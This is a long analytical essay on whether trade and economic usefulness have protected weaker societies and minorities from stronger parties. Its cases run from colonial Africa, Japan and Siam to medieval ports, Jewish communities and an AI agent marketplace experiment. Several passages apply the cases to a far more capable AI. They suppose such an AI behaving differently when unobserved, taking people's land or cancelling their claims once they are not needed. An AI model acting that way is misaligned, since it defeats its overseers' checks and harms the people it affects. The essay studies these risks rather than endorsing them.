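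The harm to Jaja came from force, but the inland producers may have gained from his removal. He had made them swear to sell only to him, and now they could deal with Europeans directly. Whether they gained depended on how many buyers replaced him, and competition was not guaranteed. In 1889 most of the Liverpool firms on the coast merged into the African Association.

### What a single buyer cost farmers in French Africa

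Colonial governments could also decide who was allowed to buy. In French Africa, they often let a few trading companies control purchases of crops such as groundnuts and cotton. *Measuring extractive institutions* (Tadei 2020) estimates what this cost African farmers by comparing the prices they received with those they could have expected in a competitive market.

The competitive price is the price in France minus the cost of getting the crop there. Suppose a sack of groundnuts sold for 100 in France and cost 25 to transport and trade. Competing buyers would have bid the African price up to about 75. If farmers received 45, the companies kept the other 30, or 40% of the competitive price. Tadei found that farmers received less than two-thirds of the competitive price on average, and estimated the loss at almost 2% of the colonies' national income a year.

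The loss to export farmers was much greater than that percentage suggests, because most production in these colonies was not for export. If export crops were worth 6% of national income at competitive prices, a one-third cut in their price would reduce national income by 2% but the growers' export earnings by a third. The estimate depends on measuring trading costs correctly, since any expenses missing from the records would be counted as profit. Tadei therefore compared the price gaps with those in other markets without colonial extraction and found that they were much larger in French Africa.

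*Extractive Institutions in Colonial Africa* finds that control over buying pushed prices far below world levels and that forced labour lowered them further. A company that pays too little normally loses its suppliers to other work or to their own farms, as in Lewis's model of coffee growers. Forced labour and compulsory crops removed those alternatives, so a company that controlled buying could offer less than people would freely have accepted.

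The effects may have lasted. African Economic History Network's *The Long-Term Effects of Extractive Institutions* reports that areas where companies cut prices more are poorer today. The companies may not have caused all of this difference, since low prices may have been easiest to impose in places that already had few roads and other buyers.

French rule was not uniquely restrictive. Estimates for British colonies suggest that companies' profit margins depended less on which empire ruled than on local conditions, such as how long an area had traded with Europe and whether European farmers also produced there. On this evidence, Britain allowed open competition mainly where it could not set up a monopoly, despite its reputation for free trade.

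## Weaker traders who kept some leverage

Jaja of Opobo and the Banda islanders lost to buyers with warships. Other weak sellers went on trading with stronger parties for decades, and a few kept their independence. Their histories suggest what a weaker side needs besides being useful.

### Selling ivory that nobody had collected yet

In the late nineteenth century, caravans from the coast of Angola carried cloth, gin, tobacco and guns to villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers and returned with ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, asks why the caravans paid for these goods instead of stealing them. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, and most villages had no defences. Caravans were also the villages' only source of guns. A caravan could leave for the coast with its loot, but the villagers could not move away. They could refuse to trade with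 a caravan that had robbed them, but this would not stop it from robbing them again.

In Leeson's model, the village first decides how much to keep in stock, then the caravan decides what to do. The numbers here are invented, but they are ranked in the same order as the model's payoffs.

| What the caravan does | Its gain if the village has a large stock | Its gain if the village has a small stock |
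|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 20 | 20 |
| Trades on the spot | 50 | 5 |
| Plunders | 80 | 10 |

A village with a large stock can expect a raid, so villagers keep little more than they need to live on. The caravan then stays at home because the journey is no longer worthwhile. The villagers are safe, but both sides lose the gains from trade.

Credit solves this problem. The caravan hands over its cloth and gin now and returns later for ivory the village has not yet collected. The deal is still worth 50 to the caravan, but the caravan has to wait for it. With a discount factor of 0.8, the deal is worth 40 today, which is better than plundering the small stock or staying at home. If the discount factor is below 0.4, the caravan stays at home. The same reasoning applies in Thompson's model of an AI that pays for zinc in advance.

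Travellers' reports fit this account. One trader, Henrique Dias de Carvalho, wrote that anyone who wanted to succeed in the region had to give credit. The German traveller Paul Pogge saw traders wait months or years for repayment. Leeson thinks villagers delayed on purpose to keep their stocks low. They also tended to take their advances in goods they soon used up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so the caravan could not take them back. An earlier article, *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy* (Leeson 2005), argues that debt gave the caravans a reason to protect villagers, since villagers could not repay if they were killed.

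Credit worked less well for villages whose wealth was in cattle or enslaved people, because they could not hide these until a buyer had paid. If a raid on such a village is worth 30, a caravan with a discount factor of 0.5 will plunder it, since trading on credit is worth only 25. These villages therefore demanded tribute before they would trade. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.8 values the same trade at 40, so it would pay up to 10 in tribute. Impatient caravans paid nothing and took what they wanted, so the tribute from peaceful traders served as insurance against the violent ones. Villages often asked for things that a later thief could not use, such as an ox they could eat at once or a European watch.

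### Credit or bondage

Leeson's evidence comes from about twenty European travellers, including traders, explorers and missionaries. They recorded creditors' complaints and chiefs' demands, but rarely what the people who gathered the rubber thought of the arrangement. The same reports could also describe people trapped by debt.

A footnote in the article describes a trader called Hassani who "got [a] chief into debt". When the chief could not repay, Hassani took ten men and ten goats. Leeson cites this as an example of how creditors punished default, but the ten men were seized for somebody else's debt. In Angola, creditors had long been able to recover debts by selling people into slavery.

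Punishment of this kind may have been necessary for credit to work. In Leeson's model, a village that defaults loses its small stock but saves no labour. But hunting elephants is hard and dangerous, and a village might have preferred losing a little food to hunting them. In that case, it would have repaid only if it feared something worse, such as losing its people.

Slow repayment could have been a strategy, or the debts could have been too large to clear. To show that caravans protected their debtors, Leeson describes how chiefs and traders from Bihe, a trading state in the Angolan highlands, had three caravans from another region plundered because they thought its ruler, Msidi, had cheated them. The incident shows that traders retaliated over bad deals, but not that they defended villagers.

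The people who collected the goods were sometimes enslaved. *The trade in slaves in Ovamboland, ca.1850-1910* (2005) concludes that after the Atlantic trade dwindled, slave labour within Africa went into producing "legitimate" exports, and slavery became more deeply rooted. A chief could therefore bargain well with a caravan while the people doing the work gained little.

The timing of credit supports Leeson's account. Travellers seldom mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when captives were the main export, but often mentioned it once ivory, rubber and wax had replaced them. The model predicts this change, because raiders can carry off people but not rubber that is still in the forest. A more direct test would compare how often caravans raided villages that owed them goods and villages that did not, but the travellers' reports contain too few cases.

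On both readings, the strong had a reason to keep the weak alive and working. The readings differ on whether the weak could refuse, which probably depended on how many buyers a village had. Leeson accepts that a caravan with a local monopoly could have paid barely more than people needed to survive. But villagers in regular contact with the coast clearly had bargaining power. The explorer Verney Cameron complained that they had so much cloth that they would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford. Even so, neither credit nor tribute stopped Portugal from conquering the interior around the turn of the century.

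### Japan under the unequal treaties

Japan had barely traded with the outside world for two centuries when an American naval squadron arrived in 1853. Its rulers had seen Britain defeat China in the Opium War and knew they could not resist a strong fleet. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) describes how the American consul, Townsend Harris, used reports of new British operations in China to press for a commercial treaty, which he got in July 1858. Britain and other powers soon signed similar treaties.

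Under these treaties, foreigners accused of crimes against Japanese people were tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese judges, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. The treaties also fixed Japan's import duties, at first 5% on some goods and 20% on most others. In 1864 Western ships bombarded Shimonoseki, and by 1866 the maximum duty was 5%. Japan still won a few concessions, including a ban on importing opium.

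Trade still made Japan richer. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used Japan's sudden opening to measure the gain. They valued Japan's imports and exports at the prices Japanese people had paid before trade began. If Japan exported silk that used to sell for 10 at home and got cloth that would have cost 15, it gained up to 5. Across all goods, this upper limit averaged about 0.22 ryō (a gold coin) per person a year from 1868 to 1875, in an economy that had produced roughly 2.4 to 4 ryō per person.

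Bernhofen and Brown conclude that Japan's gain from opening to trade was at most 8 or 9% of national income, and their later summary puts it at about 7%. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, which Japan imported because it made no woollens and its own guns were outdated. The pre-trade prices for these goods come from the tiny quantities that Dutch and Chinese merchants were allowed to sell, so this part of the estimate is the least certain. An older estimate of 65% was far too high, partly because it included the effects of new technology.

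Not everyone gained. Bernhofen and Brown cite an estimate that imported cotton goods pushed as much as a fifth of the workforce out of making cotton textiles and into other work. They also cite a study suggesting that the real wages of urban day labourers fell by half.

Japan would have lost at most 9% of its income from a break in trade, so by Hirschman's measure it was not very dependent. This gave it little bargaining power in 1858, because the Western powers were threatening to use their navies, not to stop trading. Japan also had trouble playing its buyers against each other, because the treaties contained most-favoured-nation clauses, under which any privilege it gave to one power went to the others too. It could not offer one country a special concession in return for better terms, as Native traders had done with rival fur companies.

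Japan may have been safer because foreigners expected little from it. British merchants were preoccupied with China and saw no early prospect of valuable trade in Japan, and an uprising in India was straining Britain's forces. If Japan had seemed more valuable, it might have faced a more determined attack before it had time to prepare, which counts against the claim that a valuable trading partner is a safe one.

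### How Japan got its tariffs back

Japan ended the unequal treaties in two stages. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts, effective in 1899. But Japan still had to charge low duties on the main British, French and German goods. Either side could end the new treaty after twelve years by giving a year's notice. In July 1910, Japan gave Britain and other countries notice that their treaties would end.

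The negotiations that followed show how much Japan's position had improved and where it was still weak. Its foreign minister, Komura Jutarō, thought duties on some British goods would have to rise three- or even fivefold. British manufacturers protested, and Japan's ambassador in London warned that Britain might not renew the two countries' alliance. Japan also needed loans from London. Komura offered lower duties on cotton, wool and iron if Britain kept Japanese silk and lacquerware duty-free. Under the 1911 treaty, Japan regained the right to set its own tariffs but gave Britain concessions on the rates. Cortazzi and colleagues treat this as the end of a struggle that had lasted almost half a century.

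Japan's growing strength made this possible. It had built a centralised state and defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Its industry had also grown quickly, but only after a delay. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) finds that raw materials and other primary products still made up 80% of Japanese exports 25 years after the country opened to trade. The share of manufactured goods tripled between 1883 and 1896, then stayed at around 60%.

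They attribute the change to translation. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and Japanese lacked words for many of the machines they described. Japan's government produced a technical dictionary and paid for translations, and government employees made up 74% of the translators whose affiliations the study could trace. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

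To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents. Industries with more similar wording should have gained more from the new knowledge. An industry one standard deviation higher in similarity had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the wave of translation, and on average it did not appear in regions without such books. This is good evidence that access to technical knowledge helped, although Japan was changing in many other ways at the time. Juhász and colleagues say that translation may have been necessary but was not sufficient.

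Japan therefore industrialised while foreigners still limited its tariffs. Low duties may have slowed industrialisation but did not prevent it, because nobody stopped Japan from learning. The American commercial treaty of 1858 even gave it the right to buy warships from the United States. Japan then used its growing power against a weaker neighbour, imposing its own unequal treaty on Korea in 1876 and annexing the country in 1910.

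### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, also kept its independence, but it gave up more to do so. Its 1855 treaty with Britain set import duties at 3% (*Treaty Between Great Britain and Siam*, Directory and Chronicle, 1905) and put British subjects under their consul's authority. By the 1880s, Britain held Burma to the west and France held Vietnam and Cambodia to the east.

France wanted the land east of the Mekong River, in what is now Laos. In July 1893 it gave Siam 48 hours to surrender this land and pay compensation. Siam accepted only some of the demands, so France blockaded the Siamese coast until Siam gave in. French consulates also put people beyond the reach of Siamese courts by registering them as French subjects. Their number rose from 200 to 30,000 in three years, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Threats to National Independence 1886* (2019).

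In January 1896, Britain and France each promised not to send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. The text, which The London Gazette printed that month, left the two powers free to act together, although people sometimes describe it as a guarantee of Siamese independence. The Thai ministry points out that Siam had no part in the agreement. Jeshurun (1970) adds that, from Siam's point of view, the declaration raised doubts about its territory because it covered only a limited area.

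Siam then ceded more land on its borders to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, its courts gained more authority over foreign subjects, and Britain lent Siam money for a railway. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) calls these exchanges unfair because foreigners kept valuable privileges even in Siamese courts. The ministry is not a neutral judge, but the land was very valuable. Siam regained control of its tariffs through treaties signed between 1920 and 1926, though for ten years it could charge no more than 5% on British cotton goods, iron, steel and machinery.

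The US Library of Congress's Country Studies explains that Siam survived as a useful buffer between the British and French empires. Neither empire could seize Siam without destroying what made it useful. But this protected only the centre of the country, since Britain and France could take land at the edges and still have a buffer. This protection also depended on the two empires remaining rivals.

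Siam's own efforts probably mattered too. King Chulalongkorn reorganised the government from 1892, sent students abroad and hired foreign advisers. Siamese diplomats were active in Europe, though Jeshurun notes that British and French records are not enough to judge their influence. Reform made it harder for foreigners to argue that they needed their own courts, but it would not have stopped the French gunboats in 1893.

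### Five conditions

These cases and the earlier ones suggest five things that can help a weaker trader. The table gives rough judgements of how far each was present, some of which could reasonably be different.

| Case | Rival buyers | Hard to seize in advance | Hard to copy or replace | Sellers acted together | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West central Africa | Often | Partly | Partly | No | No |
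| Japan | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Siam | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| North American fur trade | Until 1821 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Banda | Until 1621 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Bengal | Fewer after 1757 | Partly | Until factory cloth | No | No |
| Opobo | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

All these sellers had rival buyers at some point, so rivalry alone cannot explain who stayed free. Rivalry raised prices, but in Banda it also gave the Dutch a reason to invade. Selling goods that were hard to seize protected people's work better than it protected their land. The fur trappers had the strongest position as workers, but still lost their territory once Canada wanted farms more than furs.

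Japan and Siam differ from the others mainly because they had a government that could negotiate for the whole country and some time to reform it. Unity did little for Jaja without time for reform. A divided country might not have gained much from extra time either, because a government had to organise the translation of technical books and the building of an army.

Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. The conditions also come from the same histories they are meant to explain. Anyone who studied only Japan and Siam would overestimate what a capable government can do. Burma and Vietnam also had kings and central governments, and both lost their independence in the 1880s.

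The choice of cases could also make trade look more dangerous than it was, because historians write more about conquests than about peoples who traded uneventfully with stronger neighbours for centuries. But groups that a stronger party destroyed early may have left few records, which would make trade look safer than it was. A fair test would list all the weaker societies that traded with a much stronger power in, say, 1800, and record the five conditions at that date before looking at what happened to them. The cases would still not be independent, since Japan's rulers negotiated as they did partly because they knew what had happened to China.

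### How far the comparison applies to AI

In some ways, people facing a far more capable AI would be worse off than any of these traders. European empires had few people of their own in Asia and Africa, so even the Dutch on Banda needed workers to replace the islanders. An AI that could run robots would not face this shortage. It would have less reason to enslave people, but also less reason to let them stay on land it wanted.

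People might also be unable to catch up. Japanese workers could run a spinning mill as well as British ones once they had the machines and manuals. But if an AI's advantage came from thinking faster and copying itself, people could not learn to do the same from a manual. They could use other AI systems to help them keep up, as Japan bought foreign warships, but unlike warships, those systems might have aims of their own. The gap could also grow much faster than the one between Japan and Britain did.

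In other ways, people today have a better starting position than the Japanese did, who had no influence over how Townsend Harris grew up or what he wanted. AI developers choose how to train their systems, can test them before release, and can try to give them values that favour people. An AI that cared about human welfare might treat people well even when it had nothing to gain from trading with them.

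But leaders' good intentions did not always restrain the people who acted for an empire. In the 1850s, the British government told its representatives in East Asia to avoid provocation and force in opening Japan. According to Cortazzi and colleagues, representatives far from London tended to exceed such instructions or interpret them loosely. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than London could watch a consul, but they face a similar problem if the AI behaves differently when nobody is checking.

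AI systems also begin under human law, whereas the treaties of 1858 took foreigners out of Japanese courts from the start. Japan and Siam found such privileges very hard to withdraw. Siam's old treaties allowed changes only if both sides agreed, and Siam had to negotiate with one country after another. Japan's treaty of 1894 had an end date, so by 1910 Japan could let it expire, and Britain had to bargain for a replacement. Legislators who gave AI systems the right to own property or make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, could likewise make those rights lapse unless a later vote renewed them. An expiry date would protect people only if they could still enforce it when the date came.

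## Whether economic usefulness has protected people from violence

Seven histories cannot show whether useful trading partners are usually safer than others. Statistical studies come closer because they also count places where no violence occurred. Salib and Goldstein suggest that mutually profitable trade may explain why interdependent countries fight less than isolated ones, and why countries that respect the economic rights of marginalised minorities have less internal conflict. There is more research on states, but states have armies, so minorities with little force of their own are a closer parallel to people facing a far more capable AI.

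### Trade and war between states

Political scientists usually measure conflict between countries by counting militarised disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied disputes between 1950 and 1985 among pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. Pairs that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer disputes. Their book *Triangulating Peace* (2001) found the same for 1886 to 1992. When trade was one standard deviation higher, the risk of a dispute was about two-fifths lower.

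In these results, trade does little for peace if one side barely depends on it, even if the other depends on it heavily. If economies of $50 billion and $10 trillion trade $10 billion a year, that trade equals 20% of the smaller economy and 0.1% of the larger. Oneal and Russett used the lower percentage, because the less dependent government is freer to start a fight. In the maintenance example, trade with humans was a tiny part of the AI side's economy, so by this measure it would do almost nothing for peace.

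Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied 1870 to 1938 and found nearly the opposite. Extensive trade ties made disputes more likely, whether the dependence was equal or unequal. Only low or moderate ties between mutually dependent countries seemed to reduce the risk. Much of the disagreement comes from measurement, because Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade. A country that exports 1% of what it produces, all to one neighbour, looks completely dependent by that measure and almost independent by Oneal and Russett's.

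A harder problem is that conflict also affects trade. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2012 but only about 5% in 2021, largely because of the conflict that began in 2014, so the 2022 invasion looks in the data like a war between countries that traded little. Liu and Yang also found that governments import less from countries they expect trouble with. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied that trade did promote peace once the model properly accounted for distance and country size.

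In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig used disputes from 1950 to 2000 to show that trade between two countries lowered their risk of fighting each other, but openness to the rest of the world raised it. A country with many other trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them. For example, a war that would cost a country 10% of its income if it had no other suppliers might cost it only 2% if it had several. Because the risk of war can also affect trade, the economists used influences on trade that should not directly affect that risk. Both effects were strongest among countries close to each other, which have the most disputes.

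By the same logic, if AI systems traded mostly with each other, any one of them would lose little by breaking off relations with humans. An AI that could trade with many separate groups of people would also lose little by attacking just one of them.

### Three conditions for peace in medieval ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim merchants dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. In many Indian ports, they were a small minority under Hindu rulers. A Muslim cleric wrote in 1528 that the chiefs of the Malabar coast avoided oppressing Muslims because of the trade they brought, though Muslims were less than a tenth of the population.

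*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) argues that a useful minority is likely to live in lasting peace with a stronger majority if three conditions hold.

1. The minority's services complement the majority's own work.
2. The majority cannot cheaply copy or seize whatever makes those services possible.
3. Both sides have a peaceful way to share the gains.

The first condition matters because people can gain from violence against their competitors. A strong local weaver who attacks a weaker one from elsewhere may seize the victim's goods and drive a rival out of town. But if the weaver attacks a shipper and the shipper leaves, the weaver has to pay more to send cloth abroad.

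The pilgrimage to Mecca helped meet the second condition. It supported a huge textile market that Hindus could not enter, and they could not seize a network of contacts across an ocean. Overland trade was easier to copy because local merchants could divide a long route into short stages and take them over one at a time.

The third condition held because almost any Muslim could join the trade by following the pilgrimage routes. New entrants kept shippers' profits down, so local people got more of the gains and had less to seize from the traders. The traders were therefore safer partly because they could not charge high prices. A closed group of shippers could have earned more but would have been a more tempting target.

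*What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, which summarises an interview with Jha, states the third condition differently. In that version, the vulnerable group needs good alternatives so that it can credibly threaten to leave or stop producing. Muslim traders could sail to another port, but people would have nowhere comparable to go if AI systems controlled most of the world's economy.

### Fewer riots centuries later

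To test the theory, Jha compared 59 towns that had been medieval ports with other towns in what are now India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The table shows Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, at least a century after Muslims had lost their dominance of overseas trade.

| Type of town | Number of towns | Riots per town | Towns with at least one riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 0.14 | 10% |
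| Natural harbours that did not become medieval ports | 53 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Other towns | 476 | 1.12 | 42% |

After adjusting for geography, medieval history and colonial rule, Jha finds about one-fifth as many riots in the old ports as in similar towns. The ports were also about 25 percentage points less likely to have any riot. They were poorer on average, so wealth does not explain the difference. From 1950 to 1995, they were still about half as prone to riots as similar towns.

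The unused harbours are the most natural comparison, but the unadjusted difference between them and the ports is small. Nine of the harbours had a riot, compared with six of the ports. The spread of the figures implies that one harbour town had about 40 of that group's 49 riots. Without that town, the harbours would average 0.17 riots per town, close to the ports' 0.14. The gap remains when the main estimates count only whether a town had any riot, which makes them less sensitive to one violent town, but the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Riots in small towns, including many old ports, were also more likely to go unrecorded, so Jha based the main estimates on 248 better-documented towns.

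Another test supports the link with medieval trade. Silt closed many of the old harbours to ships, yet those towns remained unusually peaceful after the shipping that first encouraged peace had ended. Ports that became important only in modern times were not unusually peaceful.

Jha attributes this to organisations and customs that grew up around the trade. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community whose leaders settled in Surat in 1787, pay for clinics that also serve non-Bohras and help both groups after disasters. They also tend to choose trades that complement their neighbours'. One member recalled that when an elder brother's hardware shop was doing badly, he asked the community's religious leader for permission to sell food instead and was told to stay in hardware. In some ports, Hindu custom made anyone who sailed overseas an outcast, which kept Hindus from competing with Muslim shippers.

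Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, has a similar proportion of Muslims, but historically it was a Muslim capital where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the patronage of the powerful. In 2002 it had 24 days of rioting that killed more than 324 people, while Surat stayed mostly calm. But riots in Surat in December 1992 killed nearly 200 people, mainly in newer industrial districts far from the old trading communities.

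### Jewish communities during the Black Death

In medieval Europe, the Church restricted Christians from lending at interest, and guilds kept Jews out of many other trades. Jewish lenders and merchants therefore provided services that many towns could not easily replace. The Black Death of 1347–52 tested how much this protected them. It killed about 40% of Europe's population, and rumours spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells.

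*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) covers 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a usable estimate of plague deaths. In 58 of them, the inhabitants or authorities attacked or expelled the community. Persecution was less common where more people died. By the study's basic estimate, the risk was about 65% in a town that lost a fifth of its people and 29% in one that lost three-fifths.

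The number of deaths in each town depended largely on chance, such as when an infected ship arrived. Venice lost about 60% of its people and Milan about 15%. Before the plague, persecution had been no more or less common in the towns it later hit hardest. Higher mortality therefore probably reduced persecution, but the reason is less certain. Jedwab and colleagues argue that a shattered economy needed Jewish credit and trade more. Survivors might also have been too sick or too few to organise an attack, but Jedwab and colleagues point out that a mob needed little organisation, and that the pattern remains when towns that lost at least half their people are excluded.

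If usefulness explains the pattern, the pattern should be clearest in towns where Jews lent money. The risk fell faster in those towns as deaths rose, but from a much higher starting point. The table uses the study's estimates to compare towns with and without Jewish moneylending at the same death rate.

| Share of the town that died | Extra risk of persecution where Jews lent money |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44 percentage points |
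| 40% | 28 percentage points |
| 60% | 12 percentage points |
| 75% | None |

The estimates are imprecise, but they do not suggest that Jewish communities with moneylenders were safer in an ordinary plague town. Lending seems to have increased the danger unless about three-quarters of the population died. A similar calculation suggests that Jewish communities in the largest towns, where trade was probably more important, were at lower risk once deaths passed about a third. Usefulness may have protected communities in big trading centres, but the evidence that moneylending did so is poor.

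Jewish lenders were more useful to some people than to others. In Strasbourg, the city council tried to protect the Jewish community, which was important to the city's trade and credit, but the guilds saw Jews as competitors. Early in 1349, opponents overthrew the council. The new government destroyed the community, cancelled the debts owed to the victims and distributed their cash. One chronicler attributed the killings to money.

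Prejudice also weakened any protection. In towns near the sites of earlier accusations against Jews, the risk of persecution did not fall as deaths rose. *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* argues that the political fragmentation of the Holy Roman Empire also led to more intense persecution there.

### When the majority entered the same business

The Reformation changed who could lend money in Germany. From 1517, many regions became Protestant, and Protestant teaching was more tolerant of interest. Luther also urged his followers to educate their children, which narrowed the literacy gap between Christians and Jews. In Catholic regions, the ban on interest remained and Jews kept their special role in moneylending.

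*Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2018) covers more than 2,000 German cities from 1300 to 1900. It finds that after the Reformation, killings and expulsions of Jews increased in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. Among books printed between 1450 and 1600, the number and share with antisemitic titles also rose more in Protestant areas.

Luther's own attacks on Jews could explain this shift without any economic competition, so Becker and Pascali looked at where it was greatest. It was larger in trading cities, and cities where Jews had already been lending money before the Reformation accounted for much of it. It was also stronger in areas with Calvinist rulers. Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther and more accepting of lending at interest, so this pattern fits economic competition better than preaching. The study doesn't directly measure competition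 in the decades just after the Reformation, but in 1882 Jews still had a smaller share of banking in Protestant parts of Prussia than in Catholic parts.

The expulsion of Jewish lenders is the closest historical match to the worry that AI will learn to do human work. The lenders' neighbours had gained the skills and permission to do the same work, so they lost less by driving the lenders out, and doing so removed competitors. This was true even though the lenders had not become worse at their jobs. AI that could do human work would also lose less by harming people, but it might not see them as competitors unless they were using something it wanted.

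### Why a useful lender could become a target

In the Russian Empire, violence broke out against Jews even though nobody had replaced them in their economic roles. The law confined most Jews to the Pale of Settlement, a region in the west of the empire, and kept them out of farming in most of it. Jews made up 11% of the Pale's population but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders.

*Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) divided the region into 576 squares and recorded pogroms, mob attacks on Jews, in each from 1800 to 1927. The average square had about a 0.5% chance of a pogrom each year. Most pogroms came in three waves, when bad harvests coincided with political turmoil such as the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 or the revolutions of 1905 and 1917.

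Hardship alone did not set off these waves. The famine of 1891 was the empire's largest in the period, but it came at a politically stable time and did not lead to pogroms. Even when a crop failure, high grain prices and turmoil came together, the risk of a pogrom depended on what Jews did for a living. The estimated risk rose from zero in places with no Jewish moneylenders and few Jewish grain traders to 12.5% where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Jewish involvement in other kinds of trade did not have this effect.

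Grosfeld and colleagues explain the pattern through credit. In a bad year without turmoil, lenders often postponed or forgave debts because they wanted to keep their customers. Suppose a peasant owes 100 after a failed harvest and would bring the lender 30 a year in future profit. If the relationship has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the expected future profit is 270, so the lender does better to forgive the debt than to lose the customer. If turmoil cuts the chance to 50%, the expected profit is only 30, so the lender demands the money. The peasant cannot pay, and a mob may attack the lender.

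A collapse of policing does not fit the first two waves, when the state could still punish attackers and usually did. Other crimes also did not rise in the same way. The study's main weakness is that its occupation figures come from the 1897 census, taken after the first wave of pogroms, so the violence or the laws that followed it could have changed where Jews lived and worked. The study's data on earlier violence and antisemitic books show no sign that Jews had become lenders in places that were already more hostile to them.

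### Shares and votes in Israel

Trade might also make people less willing to fight by changing how they think about conflict. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested this before Israel's March 2015 election. They gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, worth roughly $50 to $100, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. A comparison group received no assets. Participants got no political messages.

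People who received assets were roughly five percentage points more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. The sums were too small to give anyone a financial reason to change a vote, but Jha and Shayo found that trading made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions. Because they assigned the assets at random, their study is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the historical studies.

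Owning shares changed some Israelis' attitudes in the experiment, but it gave Palestinians, the weaker side, no new power to demand better terms, and the right-wing Likud party still won the election. The result would matter most for AI if AI's owners still controlled it and might be persuaded to treat other people well. An AI that already knew how much it would lose in a conflict would learn nothing from owning shares. Human shareholders in AI companies might also become more tolerant of AI than is good for everyone else.

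### Where the findings clash

The historical studies generally support the idea that useful people are safer as long as nobody can easily replace them or profit from attacking them, but they disagree on two important points.

Services that complemented the majority's work reduced violence in the ports Jha studied, but in the Pale, the Jews who provided such services were the most exposed to it. The kind of service may explain the difference. A shipper's customers need the shipper again next season, whereas a lender's customers already have the money and can destroy the debt by attacking the lender. In the caravan trade of west central Africa, debt helped protect the weaker side, which owed money to the stronger. The weaker side in the Pale was the creditor, so the debt put it in danger.

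The studies also find different outcomes after a minority loses its special role. Indian ports stayed relatively peaceful for centuries, while hostility grew in Protestant Germany. Europeans took most of the overseas trade from Muslim merchants, so Hindu neighbours in the ports did not become direct competitors. Many Muslims there also moved into other trades that their neighbours needed. In Germany, the minority's neighbours took up lending themselves. This explanation fits both cases, but none of the studies tests it.

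### What carries over to AI

These attackers were all human, and many hated their victims. An AI might have no such prejudice, which would remove one of the main causes of the violence. It would also lack the religious loyalties and local customs that sometimes restrained people. The studies measure killings, riots and expulsions, so they cannot show whether useful people also escaped losses such as falling pay or the gradual loss of land.

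Of Jha's three conditions, people could probably meet the third most easily. Billions of workers competing to serve AI would keep their prices low, leaving little profit to seize, which would make them safer but not powerful. The second condition would be the hardest to meet, because AI systems can copy skills far more quickly than a Hindu merchant could build a rival to the pilgrimage trade.

The Russian evidence suggests a different danger, since usefulness stopped protecting people there while they were still hard to replace. Their protection depended on both sides expecting to deal with each other again. An AI that did not expect to last would have little reason to preserve a working relationship with humans, so a period of rapid change could be dangerous even while human work was still valuable.

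Debt also bears on the hope that people could live on income from AI after they stopped working. Shareholders, pensioners and citizens entitled to a share of AI's profits would be more like the lenders than the shippers. They would have a claim on what AI produced, and an AI that no court could restrain would gain by cancelling that claim. If they no longer supplied anything the AI wanted, it would lose nothing by doing so.

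## Experiments and current data on bargaining with AI

Everyone who bargained in these histories was human. Researchers have since had AI agents bargain with each other and with people, and measured who does better.

### A marketplace where the losers did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let AI agents sell their old belongings in December 2025. An AI interviewer first asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

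Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly an eighth of the price. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

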